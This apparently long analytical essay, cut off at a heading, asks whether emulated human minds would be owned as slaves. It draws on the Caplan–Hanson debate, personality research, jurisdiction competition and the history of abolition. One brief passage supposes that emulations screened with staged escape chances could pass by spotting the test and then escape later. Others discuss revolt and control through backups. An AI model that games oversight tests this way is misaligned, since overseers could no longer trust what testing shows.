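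Pritchett and Smith also indirectly tested how much hidden faults mattered. They followed 568 slaves whom New Orleans buyers bought and then resold in 1830. An owner who discovered that someone was defiant or lazy had a reason to sell him, so buyers should have paid less for people resold by ordinary owners. But the prices of these people rose by 5.9 per cent on average between the two sales, compared with 5.1 per cent for those resold by professional traders, who resold nearly everyone they bought. Either such faults made little difference to the price, or the warranty protected buyers well enough that they didn't need a discount. Only 128 of the 568 were resold by ordinary owners, so the test could have missed a small effect.

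An owner would worry much less about an emulation running away if her machine had no outside connection. Docility would then be useful only because it made her obey, and on this point Caplan's arguments are in tension. He thinks owners could use cheap and accurate threats to make any copy work to her limit. The better those threats worked, the less an owner would gain by choosing someone docile.

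Hanson makes a related argument in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be worth more than every other trait only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Owners would then have to tolerate rebellions or choose workers so docile that they lacked creativity and initiative, and either would put them at a disadvantage against employers of free workers. In the earlier example, the owner gets 85 or 90 and the free lawyer produces 100. But an owner who gets 90 still earns more than the free lawyer's employer if her wage is more than 10 above her upkeep, so this argument too is strongest when wages are close to subsistence.

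### The audit of *The Age of Em*

Caplan first thought that if owners copied robot-like people and used them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on 23 passages, and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

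In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted the errors again, leaving out two passages he thought Caplan had misread, one Caplan said he couldn't judge, and one where they disagreed about the word "participate". Caplan had accepted 7 of the other 19, which left 12 errors, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 depended on the premise that emulations are robot-like, and without that premise Hanson put his own error rate at 31 per cent.

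The percentages depend heavily on how the passages are counted. Caplan doesn't explain his 80 per cent, but he gave three of the passages he accepted the verdict "Very vague, but ok". Counting those as failures, along with everything Hanson set aside, gives 19 out of 23, or 83 per cent. Hanson gets 31 per cent by treating the six disputed passages as correct. Leaving them out gives 6 out of 13, or 46 per cent. Hanson says two more of the objections assume that emulations will always be slaves who own nothing. Counting those passages as correct too leaves 4 of the 19 wrong, or 21 per cent.

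The audit shows that about two-thirds of Caplan's objections to those pages came from his view that emulations would be docile property, but it can't show whether that view is right. Hanson asked him to name any workers who were both robot-like and among the world's most productive.

### Personality, pay and output

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and consideration for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Hanson found that researchers group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People with these tendencies are on average more neurotic, more agreeable and less open.

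Most of that profile is associated with lower earnings. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) combined 896 estimates from 63 articles and found that open, conscientious and extraverted people earned more, while agreeable and neurotic people earned less. The results for openness and conscientiousness held up in studies that controlled for intelligence and education. The overall pattern varied by culture and gender. A later meta-analysis, *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings* (2024), found effects in the same directions but called the effect of personality "modest-to-small".

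These findings are more relevant to self-owning emulations, who live on what they earn, than to owned ones. An agreeable lawyer might earn less because she does worse work, or because she does equally good work but never asks for a raise. Alderotti and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may also choose caring jobs, which tend to pay less. An owner collects the value of the work and pays no salary, so a worker who undercharges for her work would suit him well. The lower pay of agreeable people is therefore poor evidence against Caplan.

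Studies of job performance avoid this problem. In *Autonomy as a Moderator of the Relationships Between the Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (1993), the psychologists Murray Barrick and Michael Mount compared personality tests of 146 managers with supervisors' ratings of their performance. Conscientious managers got better ratings, especially in jobs that gave them a lot of freedom. In those jobs, agreeable managers got worse ratings. This is a small study of one occupation, but it suggests that agreeableness hurts performance most where people have to decide things for themselves.

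Gregory Feist's *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998) found that creative people tended to be more open, ambitious, dominant and hostile than others, and less conventional and less conscientious. Anyone choosing minds for inventive work might therefore have to accept less of the diligence that all four regimes favour.

Freedom may matter as well as temperament. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American biologists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave scientists several years to explore, tolerated early failures and let them change direction. Its scientists produced far more highly cited papers, and more flops, than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute chose its scientists carefully, so some of the difference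 may come from who they were. An owner could offer an obedient scientist the same freedom, but he would need to choose one who would use it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicts a worker much like Caplan's robot-like one, but without assuming slavery. He expects firms to drug and edit emulations until they never want to think about anything but their task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this would make them worse at their jobs. Breaks raise output even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and people who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build alliances. A reader of the post pointed out that even an emulation that did the same work with just 10 per cent less computing could take over a whole industry, so researchers would keep looking for one.

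### What foxes and dogs suggest

Caplan compares emulations to farm animals that people have bred for docility. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms in Siberia in 1959, selecting them only for how calmly they reacted to people. His colleague and successor Lyudmila Trut described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). In each generation, they let no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed. A tame elite that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs made up 18 per cent of the pups by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth.

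The experiment became famous because many of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, which seemed to show that breeding for tameness changes the whole animal. The biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had been selecting foxes for decades, and found that some of these traits had appeared there long before Belyaev began. The foxes did become tamer in Siberia, but they didn't start out as wild animals, so the speed of the change is less surprising than it seems.

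Foxes also differ from emulations because each litter mixes the genes of two parents, so breeders could eventually get foxes tamer than any they had started with. Emulations are copied exactly, so an owner could choose the most docile lawyer available and train her, but he couldn't cross two docile lawyers to get one more docile than either.

Tameness doesn't seem to have made the foxes stupid. In 2005 the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues found that tame fox kits were as good as puppies at using a person's pointing to find food, and better than kits from an unselected line. But that test measures attention to humans. *When Dogs Look Back* (2015), a study of dogs and wolves by the animal psychologist Monique Udell, is more worrying for workers expected to solve problems alone. Udell gave the animals a sealed container of food that they could open with effort. The wolves kept trying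 for longer and succeeded more often, while the dogs tended to look to a person instead. Dogs and wolves differ in many other ways, and the result may not apply to human minds, but an owner who selected for deference might get workers who stopped and waited for instructions.

### Whether one person can have both

An owner needs only one person who has both obedience and initiative, even if few people do. If both traits follow a bell curve and are unrelated, about 2,500 people in a million would be in the top 5 per cent for each. With a fairly strong negative correlation of −0.5, there would still be about 60, and any one of them could be copied to supply a whole workforce.

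Tougher competition would shrink that pool quickly. If only people in the top thousandth for both traits could keep up, one person in a million would qualify if the traits were unrelated, and probably nobody alive would if their correlation were −0.5. Hanson expects emulations to be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists and heads of state, so owners may face something closer to this stricter cutoff. Nobody has measured the correlation, and it might differ between lawyers and warehouse workers.

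Some rulers did find enslaved people who were both loyal and capable, at least for a time. Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, gave the most promising a palace education and made some of them chief ministers while they were still legally the sultan's slaves. Medieval Egypt relied on enslaved soldiers called mamluks, whose training made them loyal and formidable, but in 1250 they killed the sultan and took over the country. Men who could run an army or a province for their master could also run it for themselves, and an owner who wanted an emulation to run his firm for years would take a similar risk.

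An owner who tests emulations for obedience might also select for the ability to spot a test. Suppose he offers 1,000 candidates a staged chance to escape and keeps only those who stay. If 850 leave, 100 stay because they are obedient and 50 stay because they suspect a trap, then a third of the workers he keeps would like to escape but are clever enough to wait. The emulations who pass the most tests might be the most likely to escape when they get a real chance.

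The right to quit would weaken selection for docility. If the restless lawyer could leave, nobody would spend 15 on guarding her, and an employer would have no reason to prefer the docile lawyer, who produced 92, over the restless one, who produced 100 for the same pay. He might still prefer the docile lawyer if she accepted less, but with wages near subsistence, she could not accept much less.

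## Whether the most permissive jurisdiction would set the rule

A right to quit protects the lawyer only where a court will enforce it. Her owner could send her scan abroad in minutes and run it in a permissive jurisdiction, where the law allows uses of emulations that other places forbid. If that jurisdiction grew much faster than its neighbours, they might have to adopt its laws or lose the power to resist it.

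### The argument from growth

Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban on uploads would only delay them, because without a world government or strong agreements between countries, someone would eventually develop them somewhere. In Reddit answers reprinted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he expected most places to move slowly, with commissions and small trials, while a few left emulations largely unrestricted, perhaps through neglect. He expected those few places to soon dominate the world economy, and added that emulations might retaliate against places that had held them back.

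Shulman applied the argument to rules about how people use emulations. If economies double in weeks, a country that avoids costly rules could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their own rules, or the leading country might disarm those countries.

Growth could be this fast because emulations are easy to copy. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson explains that machines now multiply faster than the skilled workers who run them, so each extra machine adds less. If factories could make workers as fast as machines, he thinks output might double every month or faster, rather than about every fifteen years as it does today.

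Suppose two countries start with equal output. One doubles its output every month, while the other, which has stricter rules, doubles every two months. After a year, the first has grown by a factor of 4,096 (2^12) and the second by a factor of 64 (2^6), so the first economy is 64 times as large.

### What ownership would add

A country that banned emulations would give up nearly all of this growth, but one that banned only owning them would lose just whatever owned workers would produce beyond what free ones would. Shulman's argument is mainly about emulations who accept deletion for the good of their group, and a country could allow such deletion without letting anyone own emulations.

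To see how much ownership might matter, suppose both countries allow emulations and the economy of the one with only free workers doubles every month. In the other, ownership changes the growth rate by the percentage in the first column.

| Effect of ownership on the growth rate | Size relative to the free economy after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent faster | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
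| 5 per cent faster | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 per cent faster | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| No effect | equal | equal |
| 8 per cent slower | about half | about a quarter |

Two years may be long enough for the comparison, since Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two. A lead of 20 or 50 per cent would help a country, but it wouldn't let that country dictate to the other.

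The difference is even clearer if the permissive country starts with a thousandth of the output of the rest of the world. Suppose its economy doubles every month. If the rest of the world bans emulations, the small country catches up in about ten months. If the rest of the world allows them but doubles only every two months, catching up takes twenty. But if the rest of the world uses free emulations and also doubles every month, and ownership makes the small country grow 5 per cent faster, catching up takes almost 17 years. Growth would slow long before then, because both economies would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^59, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms.

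### When owners profit and the country loses

Ownership can make owners richer without making their country richer. In the earlier example, a worker whose free wage was $100 a year produced 10 per cent less when owned and cost $1 to control, so the country lost $11. Her owner still gained $79, which came out of pay she would otherwise have kept. Ownership might still speed up growth if he spent that money on new computers and she would have spent it on holidays, but if free wages were near subsistence, there would be little for him to take.

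If being owned weakens motivation, as Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias, the effect on growth could be close to zero, or below it.

American slavery may have enriched owners at the country's expense. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) uses a model of the economy to estimate that ending slavery raised total output by 9.1 per cent and eliminated slaveholders' profits. In the model, farming became less productive, but manufacturing and services grew as freed people left the fields and moved north. By that estimate, slavery had kept output about 8 per cent below its potential, the figure given in the last row of the table. The loss might be smaller with emulations, because an owner could easily move them to whatever work paid best.

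Bleakley and Rhode (2022), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, compared counties along the 1860 border between free and slave states, treating the two sides as competitors for settlers. Farmland was worth about 37 per cent less per acre on the slave side. The slave side also had fewer people despite higher wages, which Bleakley and Rhode take as a sign that free workers disliked living in a slave society. Francis, in *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border*, could not reproduce their population results for the early decades and found a significant negative effect only from 1840 onwards.

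Free emulations would have a stronger reason than those settlers to avoid a country that allowed emulations to be owned. A self-owning lawyer who sent a copy to work there might never get the copy back, so the country could lose much of its free workforce.

### Chips, power and customers

Caplan doubts that any economy could double every month. On Econlib, he argued that zoning rules and shortages of land and natural resources would get in the way, and that faster growth would run into more such obstacles. He called a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling "generous", even if emulations arrived. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

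Caplan's figure shows far too much confidence, since Hanson estimates that the economy's doubling time has already fallen from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand among farmers and fifteen years today. But the obstacles Caplan lists are real, and even a partial slowdown would matter. If the permissive country doubled every year and the strict one every two years, the permissive country would need twelve years instead of one to build a 64-fold lead, leaving time to negotiate or impose sanctions.

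A permissive country would also need advanced chips, and stricter countries might control the supply. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and an alliance of strict countries could do the same to a country that allowed emulated minds to be enslaved.

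It could also use force, as Britain did against other countries' slave ships. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few huge, dense cities, which would be easy to find and cut off from electricity. A small haven would be weakest in its first months, before it had outgrown its rivals. But if the city belonged to a nuclear power, other countries might not dare to attack it.

### Free soil and fugitive slaves

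Strict and permissive jurisdictions have existed side by side before. In 1771 James Somerset, an enslaved man whom Charles Stewart had brought to England from America, ran away. Stewart's agents caught him and put him on a ship to Jamaica to be sold. The next year Lord Mansfield, England's most senior common-law judge, ordered his release. House Divided's *Somerset v. Stewart* reprints Mansfield's statement that slavery is "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning a law made expressly to allow it, which England did not have.

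*English Common Law, Slavery and* (2008), in the Encyclopaedia of Blacks in European History and Culture, explains that the decision only stopped masters from forcing slaves out of the country, though many people thought it had freed every slave in Britain. Slavery remained legal in most British colonies for another six decades, and freedom gained in England could be lost. In 1827 the English judge Lord Stowell held that a woman named Grace, who had lived in England with her mistress, became a slave again when she returned to Antigua.

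A country could apply Mansfield's principle by treating any emulation run on a computer there as free. Owners would then have to keep their workers off that country's computers. But if a worker reached one, her owner would still have her scan and could run it again the same day.

In the United States, slaveholders got the federal government to enforce their claims in free states. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let marshals order any bystander to help them, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*. *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert, 2023) describes a Missouri slaveholder who travelled to Indianapolis in 1853 and claimed that a man called John Freeman was a slave who had escaped 17 years earlier. Freeman spent more than two months in jail before his lawyers proved that he was free.

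The free states still made slavery less valuable in neighbouring slave states. Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimates that the act raised slave prices in the northernmost slave states by up to 35 per cent relative to those further south. Buyers there must have worried a great deal about escape. *The Fugitive Slave Act*, a paper on the economics of the law, cites the historian William Freehling's view that runaways helped push slavery towards the Deep South.

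An owner who kept his emulations offline would face much less of this pressure. If copies did get out, a treaty on stolen data could work like the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. If it treated the lawyer's scan as company property, a country that banned slavery might have to send her back.

### Ships that choose their own law

Shipowners can already choose which country's law applies to their crews by registering their ships in a country with low taxes and light regulation, an arrangement called a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping by tonnage, although few of the owners live there. Crews can suffer for it. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 3,000 seafarers whose employers abandoned them in 2024, many of them still owed wages.

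But a ship has to enter port to earn money. Countries that have joined the Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, can inspect working conditions on any foreign ship that calls and detain the ship, even if its flag state never joined. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that this kind of pressure has produced a race to the middle, in which low-standard registries improved enough to keep their ships welcome in port, though not to the level of the strictest countries.

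An owner of emulated lawyers needs customers too, but their work would be harder to block than physical goods. Since 1930, the United States has banned imports made with forced labour, and customs officers can hold a suspicious container at the dock, but a contract can arrive by email with no sign of who drafted it. To keep out the work of enslaved lawyers, a country would have to make foreign firms prove that their lawyers were free, probably by letting inspectors into their data centres.

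### The data haven that failed

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs tried to put computers beyond the reach of other countries' laws. Their company, HavenCo, rented space on Sealand, a wartime gun platform seven miles off the English coast that Roy Bates, a former pirate broadcaster, had declared an independent country. Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) found that HavenCo attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. When the firm that provided its cable connection went bankrupt, service stopped for two months. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection.

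Britain and the United States could put pressure on Sealand even though neither recognised it. In 2002 the Bates family turned away a film-streaming business because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them. Later that year the family took over HavenCo. Ryan Lackey, one of its founders, said they broke their agreement with him within days and kept his computers. Bates's son disputes his account. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, because it had escaped every government that might have protected it from the government of Sealand.

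Someone who moved a million enslaved lawyers to such a place would run the same risk, since a ruler who seized the computers would also get the lawyers. A large country with reliable courts could offer owners far more security, so HavenCo's failure is weak evidence of what would happen there.

The law where the owner lives also matters. Fluffeh's *The Fall of Data Haven Sealand* quotes an Ars Technica article saying that governments care little where someone stores data if they can arrest the person. Since 2008, American prosecutors have been able to charge US citizens with forced labour committed abroad. If American courts counted emulations as persons, an American owner would probably have to emigrate along with the emulations.

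### Laws on paper and laws in practice

Research on ordinary labour standards finds that competition can raise or lower them. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), by Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002. It found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere, more so in enforcement than in written law. But *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009), by Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash, found that developing countries tended to have stronger labour laws if they exported to countries with strong ones. The link between those export markets and employers' practices was weaker.

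These studies measured matters such as the right to form a union, and countries might defend a ban on slavery much more firmly. The greater danger may be that a government keeps the ban but stops looking for violations, especially since emulations are easy to hide. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson gave an example of the incentive to evade a minimum wage by secretly running copies of oneself. If the legal wage is $100 a year and hardware costs $1 per worker, a businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million a year, or run copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers.

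Hanson concluded that high legal wages would require global governance because "free wage zones" would otherwise appear, and Hughes agreed (Hanson and Hughes). The businessman's copies are willing, so they wouldn't report him. An enslaved lawyer would report her owner if she could, so the police would have a slightly better chance of finding her, but her owner could hide her without moving to a permissive jurisdiction.

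Shulman suggests that countries that distrust each other could inspect one another using joint teams of emulations. Each country would supply copies of an emulation it trusted, and the teams would work inside every country's computers. They could send out only short, public messages, and regular rollbacks to an earlier saved state would keep them from carrying military secrets home. Countries could also use such teams to look for enslaved emulations. The inspectors would need protection too, because the rollbacks would erase their memories of any abuse by their own governments, leaving them unable to report it.

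## What the abolition of slavery suggests about emulations

Governments have inspected one another for slaves before. In the nineteenth century Britain signed treaties that let its navy search foreign ships, and courts with judges from Britain and the other country decided what to do with the ships and the people on board. Parliament had banned Britain's slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free about 800,000 people in the colonies. Historians still disagree about why it did so. Some of the causes they propose could also help free emulations, and others probably couldn't.

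### Why Britain gave up slavery

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when it stopped being profitable. In his account, the sugar colonies were in decline and the new industrialists wanted free trade. If he was right, emulations might only have to wait to be freed until owning them became unprofitable, which Hanson expects low wages to bring about.

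The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was thriving when Parliament acted against it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws partly on his figures. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, its West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Most historians now reject the idea that British slavery was already failing economically when Britain moved to end it.

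Industry may also have helped to end slavery by increasing public opposition to it. For *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Places that industrialised petitioned more. To test whether industry was the cause, they used features that predated the campaign, such as coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, to predict where industry would grow. On a surviving petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign early.

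Industrialists had little to lose from abolition. Figueroa and Fouka found only one manufacturer in the Parliament of 1833 with links to plantations, whereas 30 per cent of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership. But self-interest doesn't fully explain who supported abolition, because only 7 per cent of titled members had such links and they were no keener on it than the merchants. Industrialists also talked more about fairness and harm, even in speeches on other subjects. Slavery was still profitable, but people who didn't live off it had become rich enough to oppose it.

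The historian Christopher Brown points out in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that many people in the eighteenth century thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as many people today do about eating meat. He thinks the American Revolution changed this. Each side blamed the other for slavery, and after Britain lost the war, some Britons wondered what else was wrong with their empire. Quakers, evangelicals and an ambitious young man named Thomas Clarkson then organised a national movement. Brown says nearly all of them cared at least as much about other aims, such as making religion fashionable or building their own reputations.

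The campaign also needed luck in Parliament. The death of the prime minister William Pitt in 1806 brought in a government with several opponents of the slave trade, and the electoral reform of 1832 weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. Neither change had much to do with slavery. Kaufmann and Pape describe a "saintly logroll", in which evenly matched politicians won the support of religious reformers by adopting their cause.

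### What enslaved people did

In August 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began burning the plantations. Nearly nine-tenths of the population were slaves, and the colony was the richest in the Americas. French officials, at war with Britain and Spain and short of soldiers, declared the slaves free in 1793, and the government in Paris extended emancipation to its other colonies the next year. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to take back control. Yellow fever and the former slaves destroyed the army, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti.

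Other slave revolts rarely lasted. Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that colonial societies were built to control slaves, with punishments that included cutting off an arm or an ear. He finds it extraordinary that anyone rebelled. But even a failed revolt could matter. Tens of thousands of people rebelled in Jamaica in the last days of 1831. The authorities crushed the revolt within weeks, but it helped persuade members of Parliament that keeping slavery was dangerous.

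The philosopher William MacAskill leaves most of this out of his account of abolition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes his reason: he wants to explain the surprising parts of the story, and it is no mystery why slaves resisted. That is fair about motives, but it doesn't explain why the Haitians won, which few people in 1790 would have predicted. The historian Sean Wilentz, writing for History News Network, complains more generally about accounts in which slavery ends without abolitionists or rebellious slaves.

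### Ships, wars and money

Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole policy, including giving up its own trade, cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died as a result. Britain also had war scares with the United States and Spain. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8. More than half is profit that slave traders and exporters to the West Indies would otherwise have made, so the estimate depends on how well those businesses would have done.

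The patrols alone achieved little. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they used more than 14 per cent of the navy's fleet at their peak, captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Slavers still carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, often by switching to the flag of a country whose ships Britain couldn't search. The trade fell sharply when Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, began to enforce a ban in 1850 after British warships attacked slave ships in its waters. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* credits British pressure of all kinds with ending about four-fifths of the trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the campaign as proof that force works, and recommends using force sparingly.

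Reviews in History's *Eighty-Eight Years* summarises an older view that divides abolition in the United States into two phases. Northern states had largely acted against slavery by 1804, while in the South the conflict grew from the 1830s until the election of 1860. Southern owners controlled their state governments and chose to leave the Union rather than risk losing their slaves, and it took a civil war to free about four million people.

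### Whether abolition had to happen

MacAskill argues that slavery could have remained legal and widespread to this day. He points out that abolition happened in essentially one wave, which grew out of a single campaign that went against Britain's economic interests. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that MacAskill, who relies on Brown's work, stresses the choices that activists made, whereas Brown stresses the unusual moment in which they made them.

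Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely", given what the world was like in the eighteenth century, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that it wasn't inevitable. The two interviews are easier to reconcile if the unlikely part was the start of the movement. Once Britain had a permanent antislavery lobby, campaigners could keep trying for fifty years until the politics favoured them, and Brown agrees that this made success much more likely.

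Others think such a movement was probable. The historian David Eltis argues that once people in north-western Europe believed in equal rights and free markets, slavery became hard to defend. The evidence about industrial towns supports a version of this, since other countries industrialised too. Brown replies that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, but this is an overstatement. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before campaigners founded their committee in London, and the Haitians freed themselves. These cases aren't fully independent, because both came out of the same age of revolutions, but they make it harder to believe that abolition depended entirely on a few people in London.

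Slavery is already illegal in every country, so campaigners would have to persuade people that the existing ban covers emulations, rather than invent the idea of abolition.

### Who would campaign for them

Brown thinks British opposition to slavery spread partly because it cost its supporters little. Someone in Nottingham could sign a petition and feel virtuous, and planters thousands of miles away would bear the cost. The price of sugar did rise by about 50 per cent after emancipation, but few signatories owned slaves or worked with anyone who did.

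Many humans in an emulation economy would have more at stake than a voter in Nottingham did. In Hanson's scenario, humans can no longer earn much and live on their investments. If firms owned most emulations, a typical voter's pension would depend on slavery, as the incomes of voters in Mississippi did. Even so, if wages were close to subsistence, freeing the emulations would reduce that pension very little.

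Figueroa and Fouka's work suggests looking for a group that is growing rich without owning anyone. Self-owning lineages would fit, as would firms that rent them computers and banks that lend to them, but these groups would exist only if many emulations were already free. If the first fortunes came from owned workers, the rising class would be the slaveholders, and the same mechanism would help protect slavery.

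Campaigners would also have to make the workers visible. Wyman-McCarthy explains that eighteenth-century Britons regarded the colonies as "beyond the line", a place where ordinary moral standards were relaxed. The London committee responded with a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into it. A data centre full of enslaved emulated lawyers would look like any other, but the lawyers could describe their lives as well as any human could. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published an autobiography in 1789 that sold widely and helped the British campaign.

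Unlike any human slave, an enslaved emulation might also have a free copy. The free copy would remember the same childhood and know what the enslaved one would want to say, and she could hire a lawyer or act as one herself. She might not care about the other copies, but if she did, her testimony would be hard to dismiss.

Experts expect digital minds to demand civil rights and most people to oppose granting them. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked forecasters about the world ten years after the first conscious computer system. Their median estimate was a 70 per cent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently demanding civil rights such as self-ownership. But they expected only 30 per cent of citizens to support such rights, and only a tenth of those who answered expected a majority to do so. They saw a 37.5 per cent chance that the issue would be among the five most contentious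 in American politics.

The forecasters had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. Earlier surveys on copies of human brains suggest that people might be more generous to emulations. A cause also doesn't always need a majority of active supporters. About 20 per cent of British men over fifteen signed petitions against slavery in 1833, and Parliament acted that year, though signing a petition takes more commitment than giving an opinion in a survey.

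Some of the forecasters expected protection from harm to come before civil rights. Britain tried the same order after banning the slave trade, when it pressed colonial owners to treat slaves less cruelly. The owners' refusal to cooperate helped turn reformers towards emancipation. Owners of emulations who accepted a ban on torture might therefore keep their property longer than owners who resisted it.

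Time could be a bigger problem than opinion. The British campaign took 46 years from the founding of the London committee to the vote for emancipation, which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as 46,000 years. If the age of emulations lasts only a year or two, as Hanson expects, a human campaign at the British pace would finish long after that age had ended. Emulations could campaign among themselves much faster, but human legislators would still read their petitions at human speed.

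### Revolt against an owner with backups

Emulations would have some of the Haitians' advantages. They would soon outnumber humans, and fast ones could plan for what felt like years while their owners slept. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, quotes Shulman and Bostrom's point that such numbers would also strengthen the emulations' moral claims.

Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, but an owner could pause emulations that rebelled. A Haitian planter who killed rebels also destroyed his own capital, and replacements were expensive. An owner of emulations could restore a whole rebellious workforce to last month's saved state. He would also learn which template had rebelled and could stop using it, so each failed revolt would leave him with more obedient workers.

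The Haitians also benefited from divisions among their enemies. White colonists were fighting one another and France was at war, so French officials needed the rebels as allies. Emulations might get a similar chance if two countries or two firms were fighting and one offered freedom to the other's workers. But the offer would have to reach them, and an owner who expected such an offer could cut their outside connections.

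A frightened government might not free anyone. After the Haitian Revolution, many slaveholders elsewhere became harsher, and opponents of abolition in France could associate abolition with bloodshed. If emulations attacked a power station, the public might demand that the authorities delete them all.

### Free workers and free copies

White workers in the northern United States often opposed slavery because they didn't want to compete with slaves. Many didn't want to compete with free black workers either. In 1857, voters in Oregon rejected slavery by about three to one and, by an even larger margin, voted to keep free black people from settling there.

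Human lawyers would have good reason to vote the same way. Copying would push their pay down towards the cost of a copy even if every copy owned herself. A ban on copies would save the human lawyers' incomes, but a ban on slavery would barely help. A union that campaigned against enslaved emulations might therefore be just as hostile to free ones, and would be an unreliable ally to them once slavery was illegal.

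Self-owning emulations couldn't match the price of owned copies whose owners allow them no rest and delete them when the job is done. Because their wages would depend on ending slavery, free emulations might be its most dependable opponents, provided that they could vote or had money to spend on politics.

### Paying the owners

Parliament paid British slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Brown explains that many politicians who disliked slavery were also afraid of letting the state confiscate property. The payment let them end slavery without questioning any other kind of ownership. It came to about £25 for each person freed, and the freed people got nothing. Most of them also had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, when the colonial legislatures ended the system early under pressure from campaigners and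 the British government. In Haiti, the freed people and their children had to pay for their own freedom, because France sent warships in 1825 and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists.

Owners of emulations would presumably want compensation, as the British planters did, and the amount would depend on wages. If an emulation earns $10.10 a year and costs $10 a year to run, her owner makes at most ten cents a year. At 5 per cent interest, the right to ten cents a year is worth $2, so a government could buy out the owners of a million emulations for $2 million. At a wage of $100 a year, it would have to pay $1.8 billion. Compensation would cost least if Hanson is right about wages, and it would cost less early on, before anyone had built a large business on owned workers.

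Compensating owners for each emulation freed would give them a reason to make more copies. If the government announced a price of $1,800 per emulation, an owner could fill every computer he could rent with new copies before the deadline. When Britain compensated slave owners, officials could check claims against registers that the colonies had kept for years, and planters could not quickly produce more adults. To prevent owners from inflating their claims, a government would have to count the emulations before it announced the plan, or pay for the templates instead of each copy and let the owners keep their computers.

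Freed emulations would need hardware to run on. If the law gave them no money for it, most would have to rent it from their former owners, perhaps in exchange for years of work. This would closely resemble the British apprenticeships, except that emulations, unlike freed people who left a plantation in Jamaica, would stop existing if they left without other hardware to run on.

### How unfree labour came back

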